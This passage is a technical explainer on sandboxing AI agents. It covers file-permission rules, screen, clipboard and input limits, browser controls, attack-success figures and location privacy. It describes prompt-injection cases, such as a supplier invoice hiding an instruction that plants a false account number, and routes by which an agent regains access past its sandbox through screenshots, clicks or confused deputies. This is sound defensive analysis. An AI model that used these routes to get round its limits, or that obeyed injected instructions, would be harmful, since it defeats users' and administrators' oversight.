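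In LangChain's toolkit, the rule for Final protects the subfolder only if it comes before the rule for Reports. Docker's *Organization policies*, which covers the rules a company can set for agents in Docker's software, says that any matching deny rule takes priority, regardless of order. This is safer for a company that wants some limits to hold everywhere, but a company that denies Reports can't then allow September within it. LangChain's toolkit permits that exception if the narrower rule comes first.

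Windows normally checks permission entries set directly on a file before those inherited from its folder. Within each group, it checks entries that deny access before those that allow it. An entry that allows access, set directly on a file in the Final folder, therefore overrides a denial the file inherits.

Permissions on Windows also add up. If Final inherits write permission from Reports, adding an entry that grants only read permission doesn't remove it. Landlock, the Linux feature behind OpenShell's file rules, works similarly within one set of rules, because a permission on an outer folder also covers everything inside it. A read-only mount on Final does remove write access, provided the sandbox attaches it after the writable mount on Reports. A developer who puts a read-only path inside a writable one should therefore test it on each system by trying to change a file there.

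Rules from several places can also combine in unexpected ways. Cursor merges the lists of extra readable and writable paths from all its settings sources, so a project's settings can add a writable folder that the user's own settings leave out. In LangChain's toolkit, an agent can hand work to subagents, which inherit its rules by default. Any rules the developer gives a subagent replace the inherited ones completely. Adding a single rule for a subagent may therefore remove every inherited prohibition, since the toolkit allows whatever no rule matches.

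### The cost of marking single files

Setting a rule for each file, rather than one for the whole folder, works well for a few files that stay in place but is awkward for a folder that changes every day. If an employee lists 300 invoices one by one, the agent can't read the 301st when it arrives.

Such a list may exceed the limit on a policy's size. NVIDIA allows at most 256 read-only and read-write paths in an OpenShell policy, and Docker's *Policy concepts* sets a limit of 250 rules per policy. OpenShell also fixes its file rules when it creates the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* says that adding a path requires destroying and recreating the sandbox. A rule on the Invoices folder avoids both problems because one rule covers every invoice in it, including those that arrive later.

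Access-control entries can also cause problems when someone moves a file. A mount's rule covers any file as soon as it is in the folder, but an access-control entry belongs to the file itself. A file normally keeps its permissions when someone moves it to another folder on the same Windows drive. An invoice that the employee moves in from her downloads folder may therefore lack the entry that lets the agent read it, and one that she moves out may stay readable to the agent until MXC removes the entry.

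Saving can fail as well. Many applications, including Excel, save by writing the new version to a temporary file in the same folder and then giving it the old file's name, so that a crash halfway through doesn't destroy the document. Under the policy above, Excel could not create the temporary file because the agent may change the September report but may not add files to Reports. A script that overwrites the workbook in place would succeed. On Linux, a file that the sandbox has mounted individually can't be replaced, because the kernel treats it as in use. Even where replacement works, the new file may take its permissions from the folder and lose any set specifically on the old file.

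The simplest fix is to put the September report in its own writable folder. Excel can then save normally, but the agent can also create other files there.

Applications also keep temporary files elsewhere. Microsoft's June example makes the system's temporary folder writable because many tools fail if they can't write to it. Other programs use that folder too, so the agent may gain access to files unrelated to its task. Cursor has a setting that blocks writing to temporary folders, and the block stays on if any source of settings turns it on.

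Locks can also hinder people who share files. Matthew Skelton, quoted on jedi.be, warns that locks for agents could bring back the problems of Visual SourceSafe, an old Microsoft source-code manager in which one programmer's lock could keep everyone else from editing a file.

### The desktop demonstration

Around Microsoft's Build conference in June 2026, a Microsoft developer ran OpenClaw inside MXC and told it to delete all the files on the desktop, but the sandbox prevented it. According to The Executive Brief's *Microsoft's MXC sandbox tackles AI's biggest risk*, which doesn't name its source, the demonstration took place at a briefing before the conference. The developer added that users could mark specific files as read-only for an agent, a feature that Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents* also reports.

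Other accounts differ on what the policy was. Java Tech Enthusiast's *16 Billion Windows Users Enter the Agent Era Overnight* says a read-only policy kept 94 image files untouched. TestingCatalog's *Microsoft Build 2026 recap, from Windows to Copilot, all AI* (2026) describes Microsoft blocking OpenClaw from certain folders and says the controls held up well. Microsoft's own recap (2026) confirms that Scott Hanselman and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, showed the agent running inside MXC live in the keynote, but doesn't mention a deletion. Microsoft may have shown the test twice.

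Under a read-only policy, OpenClaw could still have opened all 94 images, so the policy would not have kept them private. Blocking all access to the folder would have stopped the agent from reading the images as well as changing them.

The demonstration is modest evidence on any of these accounts. Microsoft chose the agent and the policy, and plainly told the agent to do something the policy forbade. One success makes it plausible that the rule stops an ordinary mistake, but the demonstration did not test a deliberate attempt to defeat the sandbox.

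Microsoft's concerns about OpenClaw also went beyond deletion. TechRadar's *Microsoft says OpenClaw is "not appropriate"* reports that the company's security researchers had earlier warned people not to run it on an ordinary personal or work computer. They were concerned that it could leak data or expose credentials through normal requests, using permissions it legitimately held. For companies that still wanted to try it, they recommended a separate machine or virtual machine with no main work accounts, and credentials created for the purpose. A read-only mark on the desktop would have done little to prevent such a leak.

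### Protecting a file from change and keeping it secret

Computer security has long treated integrity and confidentiality as separate aims. Integrity means that nobody changes data improperly, and confidentiality means that nobody learns it improperly. Two models from the 1970s set out separate rules for the two aims.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote their model for military secrets. It gives every document a level of secrecy and every program a clearance. A program may not read anything above its clearance, and a program that can read secret material may not write to a less secret place. The second rule stops a program from copying a secret into a public file. Kenneth Biba's model reverses the rules to protect integrity. Its levels stand for trustworthiness, and a program may not write to anything more trustworthy than itself or read anything less trustworthy.

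A read-only path enforces the first half of Biba's model. The company treats its invoices as reliable records and the agent as less reliable, so the agent may not write to them. The rule does not enforce Bell and LaPadula's ban on copying secrets to less secret places. The agent can read an invoice, summarise it and put the summary anywhere it may write. If the whole office can open the September report, everyone there can read the bank details copied into it from the sixth request.

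The invoices' contents can also leave the computer, even though the invoice policy turns off outbound connections, because that setting restricts only what runs in the container. The agent's own process may run outside the container, and if the model is on a provider's servers, that process sends the provider whatever a command reads. The agent may also have an email tool that works outside the container. To keep the invoices confidential, the employee would have to limit which files the agent reads and every way it can send text.

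Biba's other rule, against reading less trustworthy material, applies to prompt injection. Suppliers write the invoices, and one of them could hide an instruction in the text. The read-only mark stops the agent from changing that invoice, but the agent could still follow the hidden instruction. A strict version of Biba's rule would forbid an agent that writes trusted reports from reading suppliers' text, which would make the employee's task impossible. Biba also described a milder version, in which a program's trust level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. Under that version, the agent could read the invoices but could then write only to places that the company treats as unchecked, such as a drafts folder.

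The distinction between checked and unchecked files matters most when other programs use what the agent writes. Suppose the company's accounts program imports the September report every Friday and prepares payments from it. If a hidden instruction leads the agent to enter a false account number in the report, the agent has changed only a file it was allowed to change. The accounts program, now a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, then sends the money to that account with its own authority, outside the agent's sandbox.

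The same problem arises when a coding agent edits a build script or a settings file that a developer's tools will later act on. Cursor always write-protects certain files, including the project settings of another editor, VS Code, which can contain commands for that editor to run. The accounts program needs a similar safeguard. If the agent saves its report as a draft, and the program imports only reports that the employee has approved, the employee has a chance to notice the false account number before the company pays.

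## Limits on the screen, clipboard, keyboard and browser

File rules take effect when a program opens a file. Some agents work with documents without opening the files themselves. They look at the screen and use the mouse and keyboard, much as a person would, so a read-only mark on a folder limits them much less. One example is Copilot Actions, a Windows feature that Microsoft began testing in late 2025. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes it as using vision to click, type and scroll in the user's applications.

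### The screenshot-and-click loop

An agent that works through the screen runs the same loop as one that calls a weather service, but with different tools. The agent software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model. The model generates a structured reply that names an action, such as a click at a certain position, text to type or a key to press. The software passes the action to the operating system as mouse or keyboard input, waits for the screen to change and takes another screenshot.

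Suppose the employee from the invoice example has the August report open in Excel while an agent updates the September one. The policy blocks the agent's commands from accessing the August file. But Excel has already opened that file with the employee's rights and displayed its figures, so the agent's next screenshot includes them. The operating system checked the file's permissions when Excel opened it and doesn't check them again when another program captures the screen. A message preview or an unlocked password manager can end up in a screenshot the same way.

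The agent can also get at files by clicking. If it can use the employee's copy of Excel, it can open the August report from the File menu. Excel runs outside the sandbox, so it becomes a confused deputy. An agent that can see and control the user's desktop therefore regains much of the inherited authority that the file policy took away.

Information in a screenshot may also remain stored after it leaves the screen. Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model Claude operate websites. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, anything visible in a tab where Claude is working becomes part of the conversation. Side-panel sessions go into the user's history, and the user can reopen them on other devices. When Claude works without asking for approval, an automated safety check can receive the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of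 the check.

### Permission to record the screen

On macOS, an application needs the user's explicit permission to record the screen. A separate permission, called Accessibility, lets an application control other programs. Alpert points out that these protections don't help much with agents, because an agent needs most of these permissions to act on someone's computer. Each permission also applies to the whole application rather than to a single task, so a user who allows screen recording so that an agent can fill in one form has also allowed it for later tasks.

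Windows has traditionally let ordinary desktop programs copy the screen without asking. Petri reports Microsoft's claim that MXC users can restrict an agent's access to screen capture, but how this works is unclear. Microsoft's *Create Process in Sandbox*, which documents the Windows function that builds the sandbox, lists eight common restrictions on how a process may use the desktop, but none covers screen capture. A separate setting blocks the process from using the part of Windows that manages windows and drawing. This should prevent ordinary screenshots, but it also stops the process from showing its own windows, so Microsoft recommends the setting for background work. The limit Petri describes may rely on this setting or on moving the agent to another desktop.

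### Clipboard, windows and keystrokes

Windows can group processes into a "job" and apply the same limits to all of them. Holmwood found that MXC turns the user-interface part of a policy into job limits.

Reading the clipboard and writing to it have separate limits. The clipboard holds whatever the user last copied, which may be a password, and programs on the same desktop can normally read it. Blocking reads prevents the agent from seeing this content, and blocking writes prevents it from changing what the user pastes next. If an agent replaced an account number that an employee had just copied from an invoice, she might pay the wrong supplier even though the agent had no access to the payment system.

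Microsoft's *JOBOBJECT_BASIC_UI_RESTRICTIONS structure (winnt.h)* describes another limit, which stops a process from using the handles, or internal references, of windows that belong to programs outside its job. The process also can't install hooks on those programs. Hooks let one program intercept events on their way to another, including keystrokes, so the limit blocks a common way to record what the user types. A developer can make an exception for a single window. The description covers handles, messages and hooks, but not the image of a window on the screen, so the limit may not prevent screenshots of the window.

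Input injection means generating keystrokes and clicks in software. A contained command that could type into the user's own terminal window would gain that terminal's access to files. Only newer versions of Windows can block injection for a job. Holmwood found that on older versions, MXC leaves this limit out of its request because Windows would otherwise reject the whole thing. The same policy can therefore give less protection on an older version. By contrast, Windows refuses to start a process if it can't recognise a capability that the policy names, because Microsoft doesn't want developers to unknowingly get a weaker sandbox than they intended.

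AppContainer is another defence against injected input. Its processes run at low "integrity", a label that Windows gives to less trusted programs, and Windows generally stops them from sending input to a window with a higher label.

The Windows function applies a desktop limit only if the developer asks for it. MXC's code includes a small test program that runs inside a container and checks that forbidden actions fail. Any developer could sensibly do the same. The mechanisms are old; most of the job limits date from Windows XP. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, builds its Windows sandbox partly on jobs and separate desktops.

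Microsoft also lets administrators restrict the clipboard in remote Windows sessions. They can allow copying in one direction only and choose the types of data, such as plain text or images. If an agent worked in such a session, its user could paste instructions into it, but the agent could not copy anything back. Windows Sandbox, the disposable copy of Windows, has a simpler control, a single switch that permits or forbids copying and pasting between the sandbox and the computer, according to Microsoft's *Policy CSP WindowsSandbox*.

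A rule may also cover less than its name suggests. Administrators of Microsoft's Edge browser can block listed websites from using the clipboard, but Microsoft's *Block clipboard use on specific sites* states that users can still paste there with a keyboard shortcut. An agent that uses the keyboard could presumably do the same.

All these limits suit a coding agent's commands, which rarely need a window. OpenAI's Codex goes further on Windows and runs commands on a private desktop by default. According to *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026), this stops them from sending keystrokes to the developer's desktop, using programs there or reading the clipboard. The clipboard protection probably depends on something more than the private desktop, because desktops in the same Windows session normally share one clipboard. But an agent that works through the screen has to take screenshots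 and inject input, so it needs a desktop where these do less harm.

### A separate desktop for the agent

When two people are signed in to the same Windows computer, each has a session with its own desktop and running programs. Session isolation gives the agent its own session too. In the employee's case, the agent's screenshots would show the agent's desktop, where the August report isn't open, and its clicks would reach only the programs running there. The agent's clipboard would hold what it had copied.

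Microsoft claims that this separation reduces the risk of input injection and data leaking between sessions. Microsoft also mentions UI spoofing, in which a program shows a fake window, such as a password box, to trick the user. A fake window on the agent's desktop would not appear in front of the user.

Microsoft's agent workspace, a preview feature for Copilot Actions, gives the agent its own account and desktop so that the user can keep working at the same time. Microsoft considers this more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations. An administrator has to turn the feature on, which enables it for everyone who uses the computer. In early versions, users who tried to shut down the computer could get a warning that someone else was still using it, because Windows treats the agent much like a second person.

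Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) states that the workspace relies on recognised security boundaries, and that the company will fix flaws in them under its usual security rules. That is a firmer commitment than Microsoft gave for the MXC preview, but it does not show that the workspace has few flaws.

An agent in a separate session can't see the employee's screen, so it can't explain an error message there or finish a form she has half filled in. It also can't work on changes she hasn't saved. By default, the workspace offers only programs available to every user of the computer, so it lacks any that the employee installed just for herself. Administrators can use this to control which programs an agent has, by installing programs for particular users or agents. The agent's account also lacks the employee's browser profile and saved passwords, so the agent has to sign in to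 each website again or use its own account there, which may be safer if the company gives that account fewer rights.

An agent that can't see the user's desktop may still be able to open the user's files. Agents in the workspace can get read and write access to six of the user's folders, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop. If the August report is in Documents and the agent has access to that folder, it can open the report on its own desktop. A company that wants to keep the report private therefore needs a file rule as well as a separate session.

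Giving the agent a separate desktop also doesn't stop prompt injection, which Microsoft warns can come from a program's interface as well as from a document. An invoice with a hidden instruction can mislead the agent there just as it can on the employee's desktop.

In June, Microsoft planned to support only non-interactive sessions in the initial release of MXC's session containers. These sessions suit long background jobs better than an agent that clicks through programs.

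### Why file rules do not limit a signed-in browser

The tokens that keep a user logged in to websites are usually cookies in her browser profile, the data the browser saves for her.

Suppose the employee's company also keeps the August report on a cloud drive. The agent's policy blocks the copy on her laptop, but the agent can open the cloud drive in her browser and read the report there, because the website checks her login and not the laptop's policy. Her email and bank sites work the same way. A file rule on the browser's profile folder doesn't limit what the agent does in an open browser window, but it is still worth having because it stops commands from copying the saved sessions or the browsing history, which Full Disk Access exposes on a Mac.

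By contrast, the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser could not run code in the browser, download files, or reach the file system or other applications, according to *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. It could still act on sites where the user was logged in, so it might have had extensive access to her online accounts even though it could not reach her files. OpenAI has since announced that it is shutting down Atlas and continuing its browser work in ChatGPT and Codex.

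Browsers have a strong boundary that keeps each site's cookies and data from other sites. An agent crosses it as a person does, by reading one tab and typing in another. Alpert argued in 2025 that a browser could let people choose which sites an agent may use and enforce their choice, but that only a company that controls the browser could build this properly.

### Five ways to limit the browser

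The simplest measure is to give the agent a separate browser profile, in which the user signs in only to the sites the task needs. Anthropic recommends one for Claude in Chrome, without access to sensitive accounts such as banking, healthcare and government. Atlas had a related option, a logged-out mode in which the agent used none of the existing cookies. A separate profile works because the user's other sessions aren't in it for the agent to misuse. But the protection weakens each time the user signs in to another site for convenience and forgets to sign out.

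A list of allowed sites limits where the agent can go, even if the user is signed in to other sites. Anthropic lets the owners of company accounts set an allowlist and a blocklist of sites that Claude should never use, and suggests starting with a restrictive allowlist. The browser extension is on by default for its Team plan and off for its Enterprise plan. It is also off by default in organisations with Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American law on health data. After an owner turns it on there, it still blocks every site until the owner permits specific ones or changes that default.

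In the attack on OpenAI's Operator, text on GitHub led the agent to a settings page on another site. An allowlist with only GitHub on it would have kept the agent off that page, but it would not have helped if the attacker had wanted something from the user's private repositories, which are also on GitHub.

With per-site permissions, the user decides where the agent can act. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a choice between allowing one action, always allowing actions on a site and declining. The user can review and revoke permanent permissions later. In the older version of the side panel, Claude can first draw up a plan that names the sites it will use, and it needs new permission for any other site. In the newer version, which has no such plan, Claude by default checks its own actions and asks the user only when needed, so most users won't decide site by site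 unless they change the setting.

Permission for a whole website is coarse, since on a mail site it could cover both reading one message and forwarding the entire mailbox. Anthropic therefore also limits some specific actions. Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation, even on a site with permanent permission. Anthropic also bans some actions in every mode, including purchases, permanent deletions and following instructions from emails or web pages. The last ban probably isn't an enforced permission, because it depends on the model recognising a prompt injection, and Anthropic acknowledges that the risk isn't zero.

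Of these limits, read-only browsing is the most similar to a read-only file path. Google has built a version for Chrome's Gemini agent. For each task, the browser keeps one list of origins (roughly, websites) that the agent may only read and another of origins where it may also act. Dataconomy's *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents* (2025) gives the example of a shopping site where Gemini can read the product listings but not the banner ads. An agent comparing prices could be allowed to read several shops' sites but place an order on only one.

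Google's design also limits where information can go, which file rules don't do. Dataconomy quotes the company as saying that data from the permitted origins "can only be passed on to the writable origins". This resembles Bell and LaPadula's rule against copying secrets to less secret places, but it uses a list for each task instead of levels of secrecy. The agent can still pass data from any site it reads to any site where it can write. If one of the writable sites is a shop that is dishonest, or that lets strangers post reviews containing instructions for the agent, the list alone won't keep the data safe.

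Reading a web page is also less passive than reading a file, because the browser has to send a request, and the address in that request can carry information to whoever runs the site. Some links also take effect as soon as a browser opens them, such as one that confirms a subscription. CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome* reports that Chrome checks even model-generated addresses against a list, and that new origins must pass a gate before they are added to the task. The protection therefore depends on how well that gate identifies relevant sites.

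Blocking the browser suits tasks that don't need it, such as updating a report from files on disk. Petri lists browser access among the things MXC users can restrict. Blocking the browser doesn't block the internet, since a command can fetch web pages without one, so the policy also has to turn off outbound connections. But a command that can't reach the browser's cookies can fetch only what anyone could see without logging in.

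| Control | What it takes away | What remains possible | Documented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate profile | The user's existing logins | Anything on the sites where the user signs in again | Recommended for Claude in Chrome |
| List of allowed sites | Visits to all other sites | Misuse of a site on the list | Company allowlist for Claude in Chrome |
| Per-site permission | Use of a site before the user agrees | Unintended actions on a site with permanent permission | Claude in Chrome |
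| Read-only browsing | Clicking and typing on sites marked read-only | Passing what the agent reads to a writable site | Gemini in Chrome |
| No browser | Use of the signed-in browser | Web requests by commands, unless the policy blocks them | MXC, according to Petri |

OpenAI's *Web Browsing Settings on ChatGPT Atlas* describes a "page visibility" setting that, unlike read-only browsing, could stop ChatGPT from reading a page at all. With the setting disabled for a site, ChatGPT would not read the site's pages to give on-page help such as summaries. A user could therefore read a medical portal while keeping it out of the conversation.

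1Password for Claude fills in logins directly, so neither the password nor the one-time code enters the model's context. Injected text therefore can't get the model to repeat the password. Once logged in, though, the agent still has all the access the account allows. Anthropic offers this feature only on Macs and leaves it off by default for organisations.

### Measured attack rates

Anthropic reports that prompt injection attacks on Claude in Chrome running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded less than 0.08% of the time in its internal tests, which combine attack techniques already known to work. To defend against such attacks, Anthropic says it trains the model to refuse malicious instructions, scans incoming content for injections with one classifier (a model that sorts text or actions into safe and unsafe), and checks Claude's actions with another.

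A rate below 0.08%, or fewer than 8 successes in every 10,000 attempts, is low. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and its guide doesn't give the number of attempts or say what counted as a success. If an agent begins to follow a hidden instruction and then stops, that might be counted as a successful attack in one test but not in another. Anthropic also warns that new attacks may appear that its tests didn't cover.

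The guide also doesn't report how often Claude completed the user's own task during the tests. An agent could resist every attack by refusing to do anything on an unfamiliar page, so a fuller test would report the attack success rate next to the share of tasks completed, both with and without an attack. Without those numbers, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much less useful Claude became in achieving the low rate.

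Even a low success rate matters when attacks are repeated. If each attempt had a 0.08% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 would succeed is 1 − (1 − 0.0008)^1000, or about 55%. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attack that fails once may fail every time, and one that works can be reused on many people. Still, a company with thousands of employees shouldn't treat a rate this low as zero.

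Google also treats injection as an unsolved problem despite its own defences, and lists fraudulent transactions and stolen data among the possible results. Google's *Chrome Security* describes "deterministic and probabilistic defenses". The probabilistic ones include a second model, isolated from untrusted web content, that checks the agent's actions. According to CyberInsider, if this model blocks an action, the agent has to plan again or return control to the user. The origin lists are closer to deterministic, because the browser can refuse a forbidden site however persuasive the text on a page is.

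Permission limits mainly reduce what an attacker gains from a successful attack. Suppose two agents are equally likely to follow a hidden instruction, but one uses an employee's everyday browser profile, where she is signed in to her email and bank, while the other uses a separate profile signed in only to a supplier's website. The same injection could expose years of email through the first agent but only some invoices through the second. A list of allowed sites can also reduce how many attacks an agent encounters, because it visits fewer pages that strangers control.

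Permissions help least when an attack needs only the access the task already requires, as with the false account number in the September report. The model then has to resist the attack, or a person has to notice the mistake. Anthropic's figure measures the whole product, so it can't show how much protection a separate profile or an allowlist would add.

### Using application interfaces instead of the screen

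An agent without access to the screen has to work through application interfaces, which programs provide so that other software can request data or actions from them. These interfaces can give an agent much less access than a screen does. The employee's agent could request the totals of the September invoices through an interface and get back only a list of numbers. If it used the screen instead, it would also see whatever else was in the window, including bank details, and could click every button that she could.

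Whoever sets up an interface decides how narrow it is. The GitHub assistant that Parkinson and colleagues describe, for example, had far more tools than its task needed. Windows has started to offer interfaces alongside the screen called agent connectors, which are MCP servers for Windows programs and system tools. In recent previews, they run inside the agent workspace by default, and Microsoft says Windows gets the user's permission before agents run them.

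Many programs have no such interface, particularly older ones that companies still depend on. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s new cloud PCs place AI agents under enterprise controls* describes Windows 365 for Agents as a way to automate work in these programs. The agent views and clicks on the screen of a separate cloud computer. This protects the employee's own screen and files, but not the records in the old program, where the agent can do whatever its login permits. If the program supports restricted logins, the company can give the agent one that lets it view invoices, and the program will block it from saving changes.

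## Controls on location data

An agent that books flights or checks the weather works better if it knows where the user is. Windows and macOS have a permission for location, separate from those for files and the screen. The location permission controls requests to the operating system's location service, but an agent can also learn the user's city from a file such as a hotel invoice.

### How a computer finds its position

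Every Wi-Fi access point broadcasts a name and a hardware address, which a nearby computer can read without joining the network. The computer records which access points it detects and how strong each signal is, and a location service estimates the computer's position by comparing these readings with a database of known access point locations. Some of these databases cover more than two billion networks. The Eclectic Light Company's *Getting a location* (2026) reports a median error as low as 2 to 4 metres for this method, even indoors.

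A satellite receiver needs a clear view of the sky to find a computer's location. Macs have never had satellite receivers, so they rely mainly on Wi-Fi. According to Microsoft, Windows combines whatever sources the computer has, including satellite signals, Wi-Fi, mobile phone masts and the IP address. If these fail, it can use a default location that the user has entered.

The internet address gives a much less precise location. Providers receive addresses in blocks, and commercial databases match most addresses to a town or district, sometimes with large errors. A VPN, which sends traffic through another computer, makes the user appear to be wherever that computer is.

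The location service combines these signals and passes the result to applications, so its switches control access to that result. They don't hide the internet address, because every website receives the address a program connects from. An agent with internet access can use a website to look up where it appears to be.

Programs could also once get round the location service by listing nearby Wi-Fi networks and looking up where they were. Microsoft planned to close this gap in Windows from autumn 2024 by returning "access denied" when a program requested the list without the user's consent to precise location. Microsoft still points developers to another function that returns only the name of the connected network, though a name such as "Hotel Porto Guest" can reveal where the computer is. macOS is stricter, and since macOS 14 an application has needed location permission even to read that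 name through Apple's Wi-Fi interface, according to a developer's 2026 post on Apple's website, *MDM Support for Enabling Location Services on Managed Macs*.

### The switches on Windows and macOS

Windows has a location switch for the whole device, which only an administrator can change, and another for each user's account. When both are on in Windows 11, apps can get an approximate location, and the user chooses which apps get the precise location. While an app is using the location service, an icon appears in the taskbar with the app's name.

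Windows users can't choose location access separately for each desktop app, Microsoft's term for ordinary programs that people mostly download from the internet. Many agents are desktop apps, and so are the terminals in which coding agents run. Brink's *Turn On or Off Let Apps Access Location in Windows 11* describes a single switch for all of them, "Let desktop apps access your location". A user who turns it on for a mapping program therefore also turns it on for a coding agent.

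Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about how much control users have over desktop programs' access to location. *Windows desktop apps and privacy* states that these programs show no Windows permission prompts and that the privacy settings don't control them. But Microsoft's Wi-Fi guidance describes a prompt the first time Windows blocks an app, including apps that use the older programming interfaces common in desktop programs. The device's location switch is the safest control to rely on because turning it off stops Windows from supplying a position to any program, although a program may still estimate one from other signals.

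On a Mac, users can allow or refuse location access for each app in a list, but they can't add or remove apps. The Eclectic Light Company's *What Location Services do in macOS* (2026) explains that a dedicated system service, locationd, manages these permissions, while most other privacy permissions share a system that has a command-line tool for resetting them. Location permissions have no such tool, which mattered when Apple released macOS 13.5 with a bug in the settings. For three weeks, users who had updated could neither see nor change which apps had access to their location.

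Turning location off for the whole Mac also disables Find My, which locates a lost computer, and Activation Lock, which makes a stolen one harder to use. Denying location access to a single app leaves both working. If the user grants an app access, its maker's privacy policy governs what happens to the data. An agent may also send the location to the model's provider.

Once the operating system has given a browser access to location, the browser adds its own check. Microsoft Edge, for example, asks the user the first time a site requests their position. If the user has already allowed a map site, an agent that opens the site in the user's browser can read their position off the map without a new prompt. An agent that controls the mouse might also be able to click "Allow" itself, unless its maker has blocked that action. Running the agent in a separate browser profile keeps it from using permissions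 the user has already granted, but it might still be able to click "Allow" on a new prompt.

### What an administrator can set

A company can turn off the location service on its Windows computers with the AllowLocation policy. Tenable's *CIS MS InTune for Windows 11 Level 2 v1.0.0.audit*, a file used to compare computers with a security benchmark, checks for this setting. The same policy can force location on, in which case, according to Microsoft, users can't change the location settings and Windows suppresses all consent prompts. One reason to force it on is that Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, needs the location service to locate a missing laptop. But employees then can't use those settings to deny an agent access to location data.

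*Let Windows apps access location* documents another policy, which has three lists of apps: those that always get location access, those that never do, and those for which the user decides. Administrators identify each app by its package name. A desktop program installed without a package has no such name, so the lists probably can't single out an agent installed that way.

Administrators can set Edge's default response to websites' location requests and list sites to allow or block. Van der Woude's *Managing geolocation access for websites in Microsoft Edge* shows a weather site that displays its own explanation before triggering the browser's prompt. The policy blocks only the browser's prompt, so an agent could still type a city it had learned elsewhere into a page that asks for the user's location.

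Companies have less control over Macs. Apple lets them skip the location question when a user sets up a computer, but they can't turn the service on remotely. According to the developer's post, they also can't approve location for a particular app in advance. The developer wanted both abilities for security software that checks which network a laptop has joined, but the restrictions also prevent a company from giving an agent access to location before the employee has agreed.

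### Whose permission the system checks

The operating system gives location permission to an application, and an agent inside that application uses the same permission. In OpenClaw, for example, the agent can call `location.get`, which returns coordinates, their estimated accuracy and the time of the reading. OpenClaw's *Location command* describes an app setting that is off by default. The operating system still controls what location data the app receives, so the agent gets a position only if both the setting and the operating system allow it.

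An agent can get location data from a device other than the one it runs on. OpenClaw's agent, for example, can request the location of any device connected to it, including the user's phone. If the agent runs on a laptop, turning off location there does not block requests to the phone, because the phone checks its own permission.

An agent can also get location data through another program's permission. OpenClaw's *Windows* describes a companion app that can act as a local MCP server, which lets other agents, such as Claude Code and Cursor, use its Windows functions, including location. The user has to enable the server, and a client needs its access token. Windows presumably attributes each request to the companion app, whichever agent made it, and the taskbar icon would show the companion's name. The app could then become a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own permissions on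 behalf of another program that lacks them.

Location access is harder to assess for an agent that runs in a terminal. On Windows, desktop programs share one switch, so it largely doesn't matter which terminal started the agent. According to Microsoft's Wi-Fi guidance, a program in the Windows system folder triggers no prompt when it lacks consent, so an agent that runs one of the network commands built into Windows should be refused without the user seeing it. On a Mac, an app that requests location should include a declaration of that right and an explanation for the user. A script that an agent has just written has neither, so it would probably have to go through an app that has both. OpenClaw already documents such an arrangement for controlling the screen, in which its *Peekaboo bridge* lets a command-line tool reuse the Mac permissions of the OpenClaw app.

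An agent in a virtual machine can get less location data. Apple's location service doesn't work in macOS virtual machines on recent Macs, because the virtual machines can't scan for Wi-Fi networks through the host. A virtual machine still uses the host's internet connection, so websites receive the usual IP address. On a cloud PC, they receive the data centre's IP address instead. But Windows has an "Allow location override" setting that passes the location of the user's own device to the cloud PC, if location is on for both. A company that moves an agent to the cloud partly for privacy should leave that setting off.

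### Location in MXC

After Microsoft's Build conference, Petri reported that MXC users could restrict an agent's access to location data. The Executive Brief attributes the claim to the developer who demonstrated OpenClaw before the conference, and adds that IT departments would manage the control through Intune.

Microsoft's technical descriptions don't mention a control on location data. Its June announcement covers files, the network and separate sessions. The feature list published with the code that month covers policies for files, the network and the user interface, and a copy of Microsoft's page from August lists the same three. The stable release came out in October, so a developer would need to check the installed version's policy schema for a location field before relying on one.

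The claim could still be true in a looser sense. MXC's process containers on Windows use AppContainer, which withholds most capabilities by default. Microsoft's *App capability declarations* explains that some capabilities matter only inside an AppContainer, because an ordinary program already runs as the user. If Windows treats location the same way, a contained command couldn't get the device's location unless someone had granted it access. On Linux, programs request location from the GeoClue service over a message channel, so a sandbox without that channel should block the request. The developer may also have meant the Intune policies for Windows location, which existed before MXC but apply to a device or an app rather than to an agent's task.

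MXC's network policy indirectly limits access to location data. With outbound connections off, a contained command can't look up its internet address on a website or Wi-Fi networks in an online database.

### Learning the city from permitted files

Suppose the employee with the invoices lives in Hamburg, is on a business trip, and has turned off her laptop's location service. As before, the agent may read the Invoices folder and change the September report, but its commands have no internet access. She asks the agent to add this week's expenses to the report.

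The folder now holds a prepaid hotel invoice for 21 to 25 September in Porto. The computer's clock gives the date as 23 September, so the agent can infer that she is probably in Porto. The folder also holds a photo of a restaurant receipt, taken on her iPhone the evening before. iPhones by default store the time and place in each photo, and the Mac's location settings don't remove them. This photo contains the coordinates 41.1496 and −8.6110. Changing the fourth decimal place of the latitude by one moves the point about 11 metres. With this photo, the agent can identify her city and, if the phone's reading was accurate, the restaurant where she had dinner.

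With location off, the computer's clock doesn't adjust to a new time zone by itself, and she has left it on German time. An agent that relied on the clock would wrongly place her in or near Germany. The hotel invoice could also mislead the agent if she had cancelled the trip or paid for a colleague's room.

None of this used the location service, so the taskbar icon never appeared. The policy allowed every file access. The invoice and the photo's details may also have reached the model provider.

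Files can reveal more than a location request, which returns only a current position. A folder of bookings shows where a user will be next month, and a calendar shows who she will meet there. Some services also keep old positions. If a Windows user is signed in with a Microsoft account, Microsoft may save her last known location online, where she can view or delete it on a privacy page. An agent in her signed-in browser might be able to open that page, so she should clear the record as well as turn off the location service.

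### Hiding location from an agent that books travel

To book a trip, an agent usually needs the departure city and the dates, but seldom the street. OpenClaw's Android app can share an approximate position, which it rounds to a 2-kilometre grid and shifts by a random amount that changes slowly. If the app instead drew a new, independent offset for every request, an agent could ask 100 times and average the answers, which would cut the random error to about a tenth.

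| Route to the user's position | Limit | Cost when booking a trip |
|---|---|---|
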